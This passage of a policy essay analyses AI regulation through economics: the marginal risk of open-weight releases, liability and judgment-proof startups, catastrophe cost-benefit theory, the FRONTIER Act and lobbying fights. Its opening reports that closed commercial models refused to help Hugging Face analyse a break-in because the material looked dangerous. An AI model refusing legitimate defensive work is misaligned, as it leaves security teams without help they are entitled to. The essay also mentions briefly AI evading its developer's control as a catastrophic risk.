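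The Hugging Face break-in also gave supporters of open-weight models their best example. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack because the material looked dangerous, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), so the company used open-weight models on its own machines.

### What a small developer adds

What matters about a small developer's release is how much it changes the danger, given everything that people can already download:

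added risk = chance of harm with the release − chance of harm without it

As an example with invented figures, suppose existing open-weight models create a 1% chance each year of a certain kind of attack. A volunteer publishes a copy of one of these models with the safeguards removed, which raises the chance to 1.05%, mostly by saving attackers some effort. The copy adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, even if it looks alarming by itself. Banning it would do little good, because many other people could make the same copy.

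Developers who do something new add more risk. A lab that publishes the world's most capable open-weight model gives everyone an ability they lacked, and a biology startup that trains on data nobody else has used might do the same. Moonshot applied similar reasoning to Kimi K3.1 Pro when it said it aimed not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

This test is weak because its starting point moves with each release. If 20 successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the yearly chance of an attack rises from 1% to about 2.7%. A regulator that compares each release only with the previous one would approve all of them. It would do better to compare each release with what was available at a fixed date, or to ask whether the release makes a new kind of attack possible.

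### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

These questions became a political fight in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left open the option of sanctions if Chinese companies had stolen American technology, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-source*.

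On July 22, the Little Tech Association, a new group with nearly 200 member companies, wrote to President Trump and other officials to oppose such restrictions. Its members include the email company Proton and the startup investor Y Combinator. The association said that losing access to the models would be like a tax on intelligence, and argued that a ban would raise American startups' costs while their foreign competitors kept using the models.

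Exame describes two of the letter's five principles. One is that American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. The other is that federal agencies could set stricter requirements for models controlled by foreign adversaries when used in government systems and critical infrastructure, but running or fine-tuning public weights within the United States should not by itself trigger those requirements.

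Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports that Suhail Doshi, a member of the association and founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban on Chinese AI would make hundreds of companies shut down at once. That is probably an exaggeration. The association cited a survey of founders linked to Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the companies ran most of their operations on open-weight models. But that figure covers open-weight models from every country, and many of these companies could switch to an American one at some cost. The article also cites sources who said senior officials had not seriously considered an outright ban.

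Two days later, a much wider group published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, as well as small developers such as Arcee AI, EleutherAI and Nous Research. The signatories argue that open weights let startups build on advanced models without training their own, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release, but propose protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" instead of a prohibition.

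Many signatories gain from open-weight models. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and cloud companies rent out the computers to run them on. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as warning officials about powerful open-weight models alongside Anthropic, which did not sign.

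The security case against the letter comes mainly from Anthropic. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and opposes a ban, arguing that a terrorist is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as his main counterexample.

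Neither side wants a ban. They disagree mostly about whether the government should have to show a risk before it restricts publication, as the Little Tech Association wants, or the developer should have to test a model before publishing it, as Anthropic wants. For the most capable models, Anthropic has the better argument, even though its own closed models compete with them, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable for ordinary software, because the developer can issue a fix.

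Testing in America would not bind Moonshot, however. Amodei concedes that tests would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. There is a little evidence for this in a related field, as China proposed export controls in October on AI technology for generating malware, with restrictions on some tools that find software flaws.

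### Why a lawsuit may not deter a small firm

Someone might accept that a small developer could cause a disaster and still oppose new rules, because the threat of a lawsuit should make it careful. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986 why this can fail. In what he called the judgment-proof problem, a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. If H is the harm, W is what the firm is worth, and a precaution lowers the chance of harm from p₀ to p₁, then:

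what the precaution saves the firm = (p₀ − p₁) × the smaller of H and W

Suppose a startup worth $2 million has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. Testing and fixing the model would cost $100,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000. The table compares the startup with a company worth $100 billion that has the same model, assuming a court would hold either one liable for all the damage.

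| | Everyone affected | Startup worth $2 million | Company worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without testing | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with testing | $100,000 | $200 | $100,000 |
| Saving from testing | $900,000 | $1,800 | $900,000 |
| Is that more than the $100,000 cost? | Yes | No | Yes |

The testing prevents nine times as much expected damage as it costs, but it reduces the startup's expected loss by only $1,800. Raising the damages to $10 billion would not change that figure, because the startup can lose no more than its $2 million. A firm would have to be worth at least $111 million for the threat of a lawsuit alone to make the testing worthwhile. The startup also has too strong an incentive to release the model. A yearly profit of $5,000 would more than cover its own expected loss of $2,000, while the public bears almost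 all of the other $998,000 in expected damage.

Developers have reasons besides money to be careful. Founders may fear prison or disgrace, and most don't want to contribute to anyone's death. Large companies can be judgment-proof too, because a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, more than any AI company could pay. But the gap between the harm a developer could cause and what it could pay is widest for the smallest developers, and a volunteer who publishes a model for free may have almost nothing to lose in court.

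Mandatory insurance could close part of the gap. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have to charge the startup at least $1 million a year without the testing and $100,000 with it, so the startup would have a strong reason to test. It would then pay $200,000 a year for insurance and testing, a tenth of the company's value. It also might not find an insurer willing to write the policy.

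## When a grave risk justifies the cost

In the lawsuit example, testing costs the startup $100,000 a year and prevents $900,000 of expected damage, so a law that forces the startup to test is worth having. The same comparison works for any safety rule. If a rule costs C a year and guards against a harm worth H, it pays for itself when:

reduction in the yearly probability of the harm > C / H

The table gives this break-even point for two sizes of harm. One is $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk in American frontier-safety laws. The other is $1 trillion, which a pandemic can easily cost. The rule costs each developer $150,000 a year, the same as for the hypothetical ten-person firm.

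| Who has to follow the rule | Cost per year | Reduction needed for a $1 billion harm | Reduction needed for a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $150,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 1,000 developers | $150 million | 15 in 100 | 1 in 6,700 |

For the smaller harm, a rule covering 1,000 developers must lower the yearly chance of disaster by 15 percentage points to justify its cost. It could do that only if these developers would otherwise cause such a disaster at least once every six or seven years, which few people believe. For the larger harm, a reduction of 1 in 6,700 is enough, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a rule would achieve it. Much of the disagreement over AI safety rules is therefore about how bad the worst case is.

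H can include deaths. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million, so 77,000 deaths count as about $1 trillion. The formula treats one loss of $1 trillion as no worse than a thousand losses of $1 billion. Most people would disagree, which is why they buy insurance. A society that fears ruin should likewise be willing to pay more than the formula allows.

### What covering small developers adds

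Large developers are already subject to some safety rules, so for small developers the useful test concerns the difference that covering them would make:

extra risk removed × H > extra compliance cost + value of innovation lost

A high total risk from AI does not by itself justify a rule's cost to small developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he is right, governments should spend a lot to reduce the risk. But we can't tell from his estimate how much an audit of a ten-person company would reduce it.

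Suppose AI developers together create a 1% chance each year of a $1 trillion harm, and five large labs account for nearly all of that risk. Suppose also that a rule halves the risk from each developer it covers, at a yearly cost of $30 million for each large lab and $150,000 for each small developer. All these figures are invented.

| Developers covered | Their yearly chance of causing the harm | Expected damage prevented | Compliance cost |
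|---|---|---|---|
| Five large labs | 0.98% | $4.9 billion | $150 million |
| 1,000 small developers | 0.02% | $100 million | $150 million |
| Everyone | 1% | $5 billion | $300 million |
| Only the 20 small developers that build biology models | 0.016% | $80 million | $3 million |

Covering every developer prevents $5 billion of damage for $300 million, but almost all of that benefit comes from covering the large labs. Adding the 1,000 small developers costs $50 million more than the damage it prevents, even before counting lost innovation. Adding only the 20 that build biology models prevents $80 million of damage for $3 million, so the best rule in this example bases coverage on what the model does, regardless of the developer's size.

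The result depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from small developers, which nobody has measured. If their yearly chance of causing the harm were above 0.03% rather than 0.02%, the benefit of regulating all 1,000 would exceed the compliance cost. Evidence that small developers rarely lead in dangerous abilities supports a low figure for hacking and, less certainly, for biology. The figure could rise quickly as capable models become cheaper.

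The assumption that the rule halves the risk matters just as much. A careless developer may test its model because the law requires it, but someone who wants to build a weapon will probably ignore the law. If most of the danger from small developers comes from people who want to build weapons, requiring a safety report removes very little of it.

Lost innovation is the hardest term to estimate. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) defines a rule's opportunity cost to a firm as the difference between what its resources could have earned in their best use and what they earned in compliance. It notes that this may exceed the compliance cost over time because growth compounds. If a startup spends $150,000 on compliance that it could have invested at a return of 15% a year, it gives up about $607,000 after ten years. Discounted at 5% a year, that is worth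 $373,000 today, or about two and a half times the compliance cost. The average loss is probably smaller because many startups fail, though founders may well expect such returns.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. A carmaker that has to cut emissions may invent a better engine, but a volunteer developer who has to write a risk assessment usually gains little beyond the document itself. The evidence on apps after the GDPR also points to a loss of innovation among small software developers. A regulator should therefore count some lost innovation, but should ask for evidence before accepting that the loss is several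 times the compliance cost.

### When nobody knows the probability

Both tests require a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst AI harms. Economists have debated this problem mostly in connection with climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) claims that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when the damage from a disaster has no known upper limit.

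Weitzman argued that past observations show fairly well what usually happens but include few or no extreme events, so the chance of an extreme event stays uncertain however long people watch. This uncertainty produces a "fat tail", meaning that the estimated probability of worse and worse outcomes falls only slowly. Each further loss also hurts more, because losing a dollar hurts people with little left more than it hurts rich people. Weitzman assumed that this suffering has no limit as consumption approaches zero. He then proved that the suffering grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

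Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version. Let α measure how steeply the pain of a loss rises as people get poorer, and let k measure how quickly the probability of a collapse shrinks as the collapse gets deeper. The expected loss is finite only if:

α < k + 2

If α is 3.5 and k is 1, the condition fails. Consumption is 100 times less likely to fall below a level ten times lower, but life at that level is about 316 times as bad, so each worse disaster adds more to the expected loss than the one before. If α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, each tenfold drop is about 316 times less likely and only about 32 times as bad, so each worse disaster adds less and the expected loss is finite. A fat tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

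Nordhaus doubted that either condition holds in practice. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including those during wars and revolutions, and found that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. This is useful evidence about ordinary economic disasters but much weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because a collapsing country can usually trade with its neighbors or get aid from them, and no historical data can include the end of civilization.

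He also objected to the assumption that suffering can be unlimited. That assumption implies that humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would cost a fortune. Weitzman had expected this kind of objection. An analyst can make the answer finite by capping the loss, but then the answer depends on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to these basic ideas than to the mathematics he had used to express them.

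Nordhaus's most useful point for AI law is that the theorem does not include policies. An asteroid might cause an enormous loss, but if nothing can stop it, the threat should not change what a government does. Even a correct proof that AI's expected harm is enormous would not show whether a rule for small developers reduces that harm.

Weitzman asked whether his principle would stop all progress "if taken too literally", and he wanted each danger judged case by case. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, but considered climate change more worrying. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers know roughly how often they strike. Genetically modified crops also worried him less, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few of them spread.

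AI looks worse than either by these standards. There is no long record of how often advanced AI escapes human control, and no known natural limit on the damage. A CV-screening tool, by contrast, can do only limited harm to a known number of people. Weitzman's argument therefore gives some support to frontier-safety laws and almost none to use-based ones.

### Precaution and its limits

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has examined a stricter approach, maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose an AI rule costs $10 billion a year and prevents a possible loss of $1 trillion. Under maximin, regulators would adopt the rule whether the yearly chance of that loss is one in 50 or one in a billion, while under the break-even test they would adopt it only if it lowers that chance by more than one percentage point.

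In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, a terrible general policy for regulators because it ignores how likely the outcomes are and can sacrifice large gains. He finds it more attractive when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, or when extreme outcomes are unusually likely (a "fat tail"). Even then, he sees a difficulty if removing the danger is very expensive or would also remove a chance of enormous benefits, which he calls "miracles", such as a cure for most cancers. It is hard to explain why regulators should give extra weight to an unlikely catastrophe but not to an unlikely miracle.

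Sunstein proposed a milder principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Regulators should take special care against catastrophic harms even when they cannot estimate the probability, but they should choose cost-effective precautions and consider whether those precautions create dangers of their own. For small developers, this principle favors a cheap test of the few models that might help someone make a weapon. It gives little support for fully auditing every startup, and even less for exempting a dangerous model just because its developer is small.

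Governments also face several possible catastrophes at once, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that a government cannot always judge them one by one. Their model assumes that disasters arrive at random, that each destroys part of society's consumption, and that society can prevent any of them by permanently giving up a share of its consumption. Each sacrifice leaves people poorer, which makes the next one more painful.

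Suppose society would give up 20% of its consumption to prevent any one of three identical catastrophes, and preventing each one would take 15%. Each policy passes a cost-benefit test on its own. With a common assumption about risk aversion (α = 2), the policies together change welfare as follows.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score in Martin and Pindyck's model (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
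| One | 1.063 |
| Two | 1.084 |
| Three | 1.075 |

Society should prevent two of the three threats and live with the third. This matters for proposals that could cost several percent of world income, such as a long halt to AI development. The ordinary marginal test is good enough for a rule that costs small developers $150 million a year, because a sum that small does not make society noticeably poorer.

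### Economic models of AI risk

A few economists have built models of AI itself. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. In their model, a more productive technology does more damage in a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is possible, but each year without one makes that possibility seem less likely.

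Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster in one year out of ten. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 37%, and after ten years to 26%. People therefore learn about the risk by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large enough, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption, because the damage grows with productivity.

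They also find that private firms adopt the technology too fast when they do not bear all of the damage, and that one uniform rule for every industry generally cannot fix this. That favors stricter rules where a failure would do more harm, as in the EU's AI Act. Their model concerns industries and does not address developer size.

Joshua Gans reaches the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, society learns about harms over time, no matter how little it uses the technology. Gans assumes that regulators discover harms by watching AI in real use, so slow adoption delays learning. That assumption generally favors faster adoption, particularly if people can stop using a system once they find it causes harm.

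Each model probably suits a different kind of AI. Regulators will learn about bias in hiring tools mostly from the tools employers use, and an employer can stop using a bad one. A startup with 60 customers is a fairly safe place to learn because it exposes fewer people than a market leader would. But nobody should release a model to the public to find out whether it can help make a pandemic virus. A laboratory test can provide some of that information without an irreversible release. Gans's argument therefore helps small firms under use-based laws much more than it helps developers of dangerous open-weight models.

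In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its economic output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a person's life is worth $10 million by the usual method, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American output per person. Jones then models a society that can spend money to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, though it is uncertain how well the spending works. In most of the cases he tries, the society should spend at least 1% of its output, even if it places no value on future generations.

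In the United States, 1% of output is roughly $300 billion a year. The hypothetical rule would cost 1,000 small developers $150 million, or a two-thousandth of that. If Jones is right, society can easily afford the rule, though the money might reduce more risk if spent elsewhere. His result depends on spending being reasonably effective, and there is little evidence on whether it is. It is also about what society should pay, and does not imply that startups should pay for the rule themselves.

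### Tiny probabilities, late cures and safety tools

If a harm is large enough, almost any rule can pass the break-even test. At $13 million per life, the death of everyone on Earth would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion. A $150,000 rule would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 700 billion. Nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from no change, or even from an increase, because the rule might just as easily stop a startup from inventing something that would have prevented extinction.

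Ignoring every small probability would be a mistake too. Weitzman criticizes analysts who set a small and uncertain probability to exactly zero. It is better to demand some evidence that the rule would work. The regulator should be able to describe how a developer of this kind could cause the harm and which step the rule would block. A requirement to test a virus-design model before release can meet this standard, but however large H is, a requirement that every maker of office software write about extinction probably can't.

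A second objection is that people also die when useful products are delayed. Suppose a startup's diagnostic software would save 20 lives a year, and a safety rule delays it by six months. Valued at $13 million each, the ten lives lost come to $130 million, nearly 900 times the direct cost of compliance. To make up for this, the delay would have to lower the chance of a $1 trillion harm by more than 1 in 7,700.

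Nuclear power shows how expensive safety rules can become. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that special quality requirements account for 23% of nuclear plants' concrete costs and 41% of their steel costs. The rules guard against a grave risk. But nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, so rules that made it too expensive to build have probably caused deaths as well.

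Jones examines the same trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). If AI only makes people richer, a fairly cautious society should accept very little risk of extinction, because extra money benefits people less as they get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the same society should accept a considerably higher risk, because it is then weighing lives that could be lost against lives that could be saved.

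This objection is strong for medical tools and weak for most other software. Delaying a CV-screening tool doesn't kill anyone, and delaying a product causes few deaths if a competitor already sells one that works equally well. The American frontier-safety laws would delay the diagnostic startup only if it trained a frontier model. A regulator that wanted to extend those laws to small developers would have to count such delays, ideally by product, since an average across all startups would hide the few cases that matter.

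Some small developers also reduce the risk, because they build the tools that others use for safety. EleutherAI's testing software is one example, and the open-weight models that Hugging Face used to analyze the July break-in had a similar benefit. If a rule drives such work away, the regulator has to subtract the effect:

net risk removed = risk removed from small developers' models − risk added by losing their safety work

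In the invented example, covering all 1,000 small developers lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points. If losing safety tools raises that chance by 0.004 points, the rule prevents only $60 million of expected damage, while compliance still costs $150 million. If the loss raises the chance by more than 0.01 points, the rule makes the public less safe. Nobody has estimated this effect for any actual law. The effect is plausible if a law imposes a costly duty on everyone who publishes AI software, and unlikely if it requires a test only for models above some level of danger.

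### Harms that grow with the number of people

For societal risk, the calculation is much simpler. Because the harm grows with the number of people affected, the break-even point becomes a cost per person:

harm prevented per person > C / number of people affected

In the earlier hiring example, each customer receives 5,000 applications a year and the rule has a fixed cost of $150,000.

| Developer of the hiring tool | Applications per year | Harm the rule must prevent per application |
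|---|---|---|
| Two-person startup with 11 customers | 55,000 | $2.73 |
| Ten-person firm with 60 customers | 300,000 | $0.50 |
| Thousand-person firm with 6,000 customers | 30 million | $0.005 |

Suppose an untested tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of bias, each wrongly rejected applicant loses $3,200 in earnings, and testing prevents half of these rejections. Testing then prevents $1.60 of harm per application. This is equivalent to the $8,000 per customer assumed in the earlier example of an efficient exemption, so the result is the same.

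These numbers are invented, but a regulator could estimate the real ones, because biased rejections are common enough to measure. The regulator doesn't need maximin or a theorem about infinite losses, because the damage has an obvious limit and an exemption for small firms can be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake.

Hiring software should still be compared with what employers would use without it. A rule that delays the software harms applicants if employers would otherwise rely on recruiters who are more biased, and helps them if the recruiters are less biased. A startup can't prove which is true without testing, which is an argument for keeping some cheap version of the test even for the smallest firms.

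The harm may also grow faster than the number of applicants. Someone wrongly rejected by one startup's tool can apply to an employer that uses a different tool, but if most employers buy from the same market leader, the same error can lead all of those employers to reject her. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who all use the same algorithm can make worse hiring decisions overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. This is another reason to require more of a market leader than of a startup.

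Cost-benefit analysis is more limited for discrimination than for catastrophes, because anti-discrimination law protects an applicant even if treating her fairly costs more than she gains from it. A regulator can use the analysis to decide who must test in advance, but a startup exempt from testing still wrongs an applicant if it discriminates against her, and she should be able to sue.

### The FRONTIER Act's risk-benefit test

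The July text of the FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives, turns a comparison of this kind into a legal standard. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. In symbols, a model's safeguards are acceptable if:

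expected benefits > expected catastrophic harm

The definition avoids the main fault of maximin because officials have to consider both the probability of harm and what society would lose by keeping a model off the market. A very useful model could pass despite a considerable risk, while a model with no benefits could not pass however small its risk. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for setting one public standard.

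But it measures whether the model as a whole does more good than harm, and a regulator also needs to know whether another precaution would be worth its cost. Two hypothetical models, one from a large lab and one from a small lab, illustrate the difference.

| | Large lab's model | Small lab's model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits per year | $20 billion | $5 million |
| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
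| Expected harm per year | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Do its benefits outweigh its risk? | Yes | No |

The large lab's model passes, although it is a thousand times as dangerous. Suppose the lab could halve the model's risk with a $50 million safeguard. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, a hundred times its cost, but the definition does not require it because the model already passes. Congress could fix this by also requiring every safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

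The bill does not specify whose benefits count. If a company's profits count in full, a popular model gets credit for money that customers might otherwise have paid to a competitor. Only the benefits and risks that this particular model adds should count. The people who benefit may also be different from those who die, but the definition adds up the benefits and harms without accounting for this difference.

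Who makes the calculation is also controversial. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill lets AI companies use their own cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release a high-risk model. A company that earns revenue from a release has a reason to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risk.

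The bill addresses this with licensed verifiers, outside organizations that assess very large developers. Rep. Trahan's office says the definition is the benchmark they use. A verifier can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice, so it has a reason to be strict. But the developer chooses its own verifier, and King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, expects developers to avoid slow or expensive ones. Developers could avoid strict ones for the same reason.

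The bill does not apply this benchmark to small developers, or even to those in its middle tier. King compares the middle tier's yearly audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, which takes far less work than judging whether the argument is sound. The exemption spares small developers an expensive assessment based on very uncertain numbers. Lau and colleagues mention no change to the definition in Trahan's reworked version of the bill.

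Emergency orders, which can also apply to a small frontier developer, do not depend on this definition. The bill bases them on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as one that is present or impending, with no mention of benefits. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore suspend a small lab's model without first showing that it does more harm than good. That is reasonable for a short suspension, when there may be no time to estimate the model's benefits. It is harder to justify if the Secretary keeps renewing the order, because customers lose more of those benefits the longer the suspension lasts.

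## Whether safety rules protect large companies from small rivals

Some critics believe that AI safety laws will mainly protect the largest developers from competition. They argue that rules raise every developer's costs and that only large companies can afford the increase. As a result, they say, large companies ask for rules, small ones close or never start, and the few companies left hold a dangerous amount of power.

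The best-known critic is David Sacks. In October 2025, while still advising President Trump, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In August 2026 he called proposals for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licenses (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

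Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits "are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot." It adds that Meta's open models would be especially exposed. The Little Tech Association made a related point in its July letter on Chinese open-weight models.

Meatpacking and aviation offer precedents. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* recounts that Chicago's big meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers fought mainly over who would pay for it, which the Treasury ended up doing. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

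The frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois let a startup train or release a model without anyone's permission, whereas an airline could not fly without the board's approval. These laws also put fewer duties on a company below the threshold, which weakens Townhall's warning that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and startups would not. The claim about costs is much stronger for use-based laws, which can apply to a firm with one customer.

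### What large developers have asked for

Anthropic has mostly asked for exemptions for startups, whereas a company that wanted to burden them would ask for expensive duties and low thresholds. Anthropic gave California's SB 1047 cautious support in 2024, after the legislature had adopted some of the changes it wanted. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly. It also reports that co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit everyone.

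OpenAI said it could "live with" SB 53 only after the bill had passed. By 2026 it had become more supportive, endorsing Illinois's SB 315, the only one of the three state laws that requires audits. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the laws of all three states, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. But it wants Congress to copy those laws and then stop states from adding to them, a plan that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism".

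These endorsements probably cost the companies little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law. If a company already publishes a safety framework, a law that requires one costs it almost nothing and makes its competitors do the same work. Anthropic (2025) made a version of this argument when it said that SB 53 would create a level playing field. SB 53 does raise rivals' costs, but mostly those of other large developers.

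Sacks has also accused the leading companies of trying to form a cartel. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that they slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices, and OpenAI joined within a day. Such an agreement raises antitrust questions. But a voluntary slowdown at the frontier would give small rivals a chance to catch up, unless the government made those rivals slow down too.

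### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published the text of a draft federal bill and reported that Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that no other agency could suspend a model and that the bill would override some state laws.

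Most safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. The blogger thezvi collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, particularly on emergency powers and letting officials write detailed rules. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft would take away states' power to stop a dangerous model while making the equivalent federal power very hard to use. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft fell short of Anthropic's own June framework, in which the company said Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime.

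Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the section on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds. His reply appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Sacks complained that the draft covered too many companies.

If this was an attempt at capture, it was not the kind Sacks describes. The draft would make it harder for the government to stop Anthropic, but also equally harder to stop a startup with a frontier model. Any harm from that weakness would fall on the public, not on small competitors. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

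### Lobbying and campaign money

Political donations show that the AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs), launched in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of that year, by its own account. Its largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes PACs with such backers as spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them.

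A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. By Sledge's count in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in a single race.

Anthropic spent more lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

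Some donors opposed to regulation later withdrew money. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Most of the Republicans whom AI PACs backed in November lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). We can infer little about AI from those losses, because Democrats won both houses of Congress that day.

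Not all large developers want regulation. OpenAI endorsed a state safety law while its president was one of the biggest donors to a network that fights such laws. One possible explanation is that OpenAI can accept modest rules but wants a single national set.

### How a law could burden firms it exempts

A frontier-safety law can still affect small developers indirectly, because many of them depend on large ones. Nobody has measured these effects, but some are easy to bound.

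Higher prices are probably the smallest part of the problem. Suppose a large lab with $10 billion in annual revenue spends $30 million a year on compliance and passes the whole cost on to its customers. Prices would rise by 0.3%, so a startup that pays $200,000 a year for access to the lab's model would pay another $600.

Contract terms could cost small developers more. A lab that has to report a serious incident within 72 hours will want its customers to report problems even faster. It may also require them to verify their users' identities or keep extra records. A bank might get such a clause removed, but a ten-person firm can't negotiate with a supplier of that size, so it has to accept the terms or rebuild its product on another model.

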